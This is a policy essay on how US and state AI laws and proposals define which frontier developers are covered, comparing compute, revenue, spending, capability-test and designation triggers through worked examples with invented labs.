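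If AI systems start to automate AI research, a developer might also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then train an equally powerful model below it. Legislators would have to decide whether the second model should have the same legal status as the first and, if so, how much of the discovery must have come from the first model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a company can create dangers that don't come from any single model. It might let spies steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. It might also own a highly capable model that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker one that does, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart.

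They compare AI with finance. American banking rules often apply to the bank itself, because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug rules apply to each drug, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI services are more like banking, because developers keep running and changing them.

They reply that a high spending threshold leaves small companies alone, which lowers the burden on start-ups and reduces the pressure towards a concentrated market. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier, and the threshold lets officials with little time or technical knowledge concentrate on those. They expect legislators to update a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models.

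The argument about company-wide dangers supports broader duties more than it supports a spending trigger. A law could cover any developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations and require it to protect its training methods and vet its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this would bring many of the same benefits, and call it a possible step towards their own approach. So the case for a spending trigger rests mainly on the faults of compute as a trigger and on the need to spare small firms.

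They address two objections. The first is that a company might divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few companies involved. The second is that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, which developers with smaller budgets could train. They concede that a spending trigger may then be inadequate, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those models.

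*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute that Ball (2025) wrote alone, uses the same $1 billion threshold but adds up spending over 36 months. For a company with steady spending, that is only $333 million a year, a third of the amount in the joint paper. The draft would count a company that owns 25% of a developer as its affiliate, so Nvidia's stake in Safe Superintelligence, estimated earlier at about 14%, would probably not make it one. A newly covered developer would have 120 days to publish its safety framework after its audited accounts first show the spending, which is a flaw because a private lab may finish its audit months late or not have one.

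### Anthropic's "or"

Anthropic (2026) combined all three measures in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The duties would apply to a developer that builds models requiring more than 10^25 operations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Only revenue from AI counts, so a hospital group with an AI project would not qualify through its medical income, though it could in California.

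The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. Anthropic based its thresholds on the current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model, and suggested adding a capability test if the compute needed falls. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

Because meeting either money test is enough, the framework would cover a rich lab before it had sold anything. Its main weakness is that it has no lower tier. A developer that met neither test would have none of the framework's duties, not even incident reporting, however capable its model was. Anthropic's earlier proposal had a lower revenue threshold. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, it suggested covering companies with about $100 million in revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. The new revenue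 figure matches the one in the state laws, which may be why Anthropic chose it.

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft bill. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in its framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a statement that the draft translated those ideas but left some things out (reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

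The draft therefore probably keeps the "or" between the revenue and spending thresholds, but this is unconfirmed. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the test of $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending to the June framework, not to the draft. If the drafters changed the "or" to "and", the bill would exempt every lab without sales.

### The FRONTIER Act's "and"

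The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has three tiers. It adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | The same, plus more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
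| Very large frontier developer | The same, but more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months |

Developers in a higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier.

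The bill recalculates the 36-month totals on the first day of every month, so it could cover a growing lab much sooner than California's test, which uses the previous year's revenue. A new lab that spent $125 million a month would reach $1 billion in eight months. If it also had enough revenue, it would then have 90 days or until a year after enactment, whichever was later, to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

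An earlier discussion draft by the same two representatives, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue passed a threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a lab with plenty of capital but no revenue could train frontier models without any obligations under the draft, and welcomed the FRONTIER Act for fixing this.

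That fix is only partial, because such a lab would now have the basic duties but could not enter the large tier however much it spent. The bill requires revenue as well as spending for that tier. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", which understates the importance of the revenue condition, and the office gives no reason for including it.

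Even so, the FRONTIER Act's basic tier is much stronger than California's. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day against frontier developers of every size, while California can fine only large ones. A developer would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last up to 45 days provisionally or 90 days after a final finding, with renewals.

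But officials can suspend only a model they know to be dangerous. A lab outside the large tier would not have to assess its own risks, hire an auditor or register with the government.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its gaps hard to close, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold to cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, and to account for better algorithms. But better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, the Under Secretary could not cover it without a new law.

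States probably couldn't cover it either. The bill would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets.

### Where the bills stand

CNA reported that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026 and was out of session until after the midterm elections. The FRONTIER Act was before the House, and Anthropic's draft had no announced sponsor. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered Anthropic's draft reasonable but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. He was judging the whole bill, however, and Anthropic's draft may be stricter for a pre-revenue lab if it keeps the "or".

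In September, Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were working on a third bill, and thought it was the only one with a chance before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The senators had not yet published the text, so outsiders could not compare its trigger with the others. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported in October that they had drafted the bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, an undated summary of reporting by Punchbowl News, attributes a delay to disagreements with Anthropic. That account rests on unnamed sources.

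### Four invented labs

The table applies each test to four invented labs. The labs have no affiliates, their yearly figures have been steady for three years, and all their revenue and spending relate to general-purpose AI.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | None | $200 million | $100 million | $20 billion |
| Yearly AI spending | $1.5 billion | $600 million | $300 million | $15 billion |
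| Largest training run | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| California, full duties | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ball's draft statute | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier or above | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Lab A, the pre-revenue lab, has spent $4.5 billion over three years, more than four times what the FRONTIER Act's large tier requires. But its lack of revenue keeps it out of that tier and California's upper tier. It would still have the basic duties under California's law and the FRONTIER Act.

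Lab B never reaches $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending in a single year, so it falls outside California's full duties, Anthropic's framework and the joint Carnegie proposal. Over three years, however, it has earned $600 million and spent $1.8 billion, so it falls in the FRONTIER Act's large tier and Ball's draft would cover it. If it were a new company spending $50 million a month, it would take 20 months to reach $1 billion.

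Lab C meets Anthropic's compute threshold but neither of its financial thresholds. Its $900 million in spending over three years is just below Ball's threshold. Its compute is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so it would not have even the Act's basic duties. The European Union, by contrast, would presume that its model poses systemic risk. Lab D is far above every threshold and would be in the FRONTIER Act's very large tier.

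If C is training compute, R is revenue and S is AI spending, the rules for the full duties are:

- California: C > 10^26 and R > $500 million in the previous year.
- Anthropic: C > 10^25 and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion, both per year).
- FRONTIER Act: C > 10^26 and R > $50 million and S ≥ $1 billion, both over 36 months.

Adding a condition to a trigger with "and" can only reduce the number of developers it covers, while adding one with "or" can only increase it. The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's, but any threshold above zero excludes a lab with no revenue.

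A lab with a lot of cash might still have revenue under the FRONTIER Act, though, because the Act does not define "gross revenues" and interest might count. If it did, and Lab A kept $2 billion in the bank at 4%, it would earn $80 million a year and pass the revenue test within eight months. Companies outside finance usually report interest separately from revenue, so Lab A could probably convince a court that interest doesn't count, but Congress should not leave that question to a court.

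Changing the FRONTIER Act's "and" to "or" would cover Lab A, but it would also impose the full duties on a small developer with $20 million in yearly sales and one model just above 10^26 operations, because its sales over three years would exceed the $50 million revenue threshold. Deleting the revenue condition and keeping the spending test would work better. The large tier would then cover Labs A, B and D but not C.

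### What a spending test misses

Spending is still a proxy. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $56 million at the rental price used earlier, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion a year would pay for almost 18. A developer with modest other costs could train a frontier model every year and stay well below their threshold. DeepSeek, with implied costs of about $300 million a year, would probably have met none of these spending thresholds before it paid for its planned data center.

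The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns against thresholds based on the developer, so it conflicts with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Its objection, that small entities can build risky models, counts heavily against California's revenue test. The objection is weaker against a test of AI spending, which at least measures what a developer puts into its models, but it still applies when a lab that spends little builds a dangerous model.

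The wording of a spending test can also change which labs it covers. Ball counts spending that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier research. If a lab used a chip cluster for training 45% of the time and for serving customers the rest, it could argue that none of the cluster's cost counts. The FRONTIER Act counts spending "attributable" to AI development, which suggests that 45% of the cost would count. The Act also counts purchases whether or not accountants spread their cost over several years, so a lab could not use that method to keep a large chip order below the threshold.

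The FRONTIER Act also counts spending on security and evaluation. Suppose a lab has spent $990 million over the past 36 months and is considering spending another $20 million on security. That would take it over $1 billion and trigger the full duties, so the bill would give the lab a reason to delay the security work. Congress could exclude security and evaluation from the total, but labs might then relabel other work as security.

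### Compute alone

A law could avoid questions about money by imposing the full duties on every developer above the compute threshold. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal take this approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would have to test any system trained with more than 10^26 operations before its developer could release it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

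Like Ball's draft, this test covers A, B and D and leaves out C. The two differ on a smaller developer, Lab E, which has no revenue, spends $100 million a year, and has used about $67 million of one year's budget to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Full duties at $3 million a year would take 3% of Lab E's spending, compared with 0.2% at Lab A and 0.02% at Lab D.

That is a significant burden for Lab E, but it probably wouldn't put the lab out of business. Government testing before release could hurt it more, because each month of delay would cost it about $8 million. Falling chip prices will also bring more labs like E above the threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that officials would then spend their time on developers far behind the frontier.

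### Testing what a model can do

Danger comes mostly from a model's abilities, so the most direct trigger would be the results of tests for those abilities. A developer whose model gave expert help with biological weapons would face the full duties, whatever the model had cost to train. This trigger would cover dangerous models like Lab C's that the other American triggers miss, and spare harmless models that used a lot of compute.

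Ball and Ramakrishnan think a trigger based on a model's dangerous abilities would be premature. People still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and a model may develop them partway through training, when they are hardest to measure. One purpose of regulation is to gather evidence before anybody knows that a model is dangerous, and a law that applies only afterwards cannot do that. They also warn that the trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

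The last problem is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a test costs a lab $500,000, and the lab thinks there is a 30% chance that it will reveal a dangerous ability and bring duties costing $5 million. Testing has an expected cost of

$0.5 million + 0.3 × $5 million = $2 million,

while not testing costs nothing. A careful lab may test anyway, because it wants to know or fears a lawsuit, but the law would be penalizing it for doing so.

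The law could instead treat every model above a compute threshold as dangerous until tests showed otherwise. A lab that did not test would pay the full $5 million, so testing would save it an expected $3 million. Testing would be the better choice unless the lab put the chance of a bad result above 90%. The European rule works somewhat like this, since a developer above 10^25 operations can try to persuade the Commission that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities.

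Presuming that untested models are dangerous removes the incentive to skip testing, but it creates an incentive to test badly. A lab that wants its model to look safe can ask it easy questions or give it too little computing power to answer hard ones. Outside evaluators would therefore have to choose and run the tests, and there may be too few evaluators to do so. Until there are more, capability tests are better suited to releasing developers from duties than to deciding which developers have them.

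### Designation by a regulator

A regulator could also choose developers one at a time, based on their funding, chips, staff and research. It could cover Lab A before its first sale, cover a low-budget developer like Lab C after an unexpected advance, and leave out an ordinary company that had crossed a numerical threshold by accident.

The weakness of letting regulators choose which companies to cover is that a company can fight the decision in court. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of regulators designate financial companies other than banks for stricter supervision. The council designated the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge canceled the designation, partly because the council had not considered its cost to the company. An AI lab could develop several generations of models during a case of that length.

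Legislators may also be reluctant to let others decide which developers are covered. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California State Assembly lists removing this power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

To designate a developer, the regulator also has to know that it exists and what it is training. None of the four invented labs has to sell shares to the public or publish its plans, and a lab like A may have no product to attract attention. A law could require every developer to notify the regulator when it begins a training run above 10^26 operations. That notice would cost very little, and the FRONTIER Act could require it by extending its registration duty to all frontier developers.

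Designation therefore works better as a supplement to a numerical test than as a replacement. The test would cover most developers automatically, and the regulator would have to give reasons only for the exceptions. Anthropic's annual review has a similar purpose, although Anthropic wants procedural and judicial limits on the agency's discretion.

### Different triggers for different duties

These proposals mostly use one trigger for a package of duties. But the duties prevent different harms and have different costs, so a law could give each duty its own trigger.

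Ball's draft already does this in part. It uses a $1 billion spending threshold to decide who must write a framework for catastrophic risks. A separate duty, to publish a document explaining how a model should behave, applies to developers whose products minors may use and that have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States. It also applies to any developer of a language model designed mainly for children, regardless of how many users it has. The number of users is a sensible measure for a duty that protects users, but it would be a poor one for a duty to stop theft.

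| Duty | Possible trigger | Labs with the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect unreleased weights, test for dangerous abilities, report incidents | More than 10^26 operations | A, B, D and E |
| Publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor | The same, plus $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | A, B and D |
| Pay for continuing outside verification | The same, but $10 billion in AI spending | D |
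| Monitor misuse of the developer's own service | Number of users | Depends on their users |

The first row contains the main change from present law. California and the FRONTIER Act both require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they cover the protection of weights in the safety framework, which only large developers have to write. Under the FRONTIER Act, Labs A and E would have to report a theft of their weights but would have no duty to prevent one.

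Security is expensive for a small lab. The round-the-clock monitoring estimated earlier at $1.5 million a year would take 1.5% of Lab E's spending. But a model stolen from Lab E would be just as dangerous as the same model stolen from a larger lab. The case for requiring Lab E to pay for an audit is weaker. At $2 million, an audit would cost more than the monitoring and take up an auditor's time that might do more good at a company with several frontier models.

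Excusing Lab E from audits leaves the government relying on the lab's word about its security. A regulator could reduce this problem by inspecting a few randomly chosen small developers each year and fining any that had lied. This would take some money and staff, but far less than auditing every lab.

Sorting duties this way makes a law longer, and a developer might have to track its compute, spending and users at once. It also gives lobbyists more thresholds to bargain over. Legislators can limit these problems by using only a few tiers, as the FRONTIER Act does, and by measuring spending the same way for every duty that depends on it.
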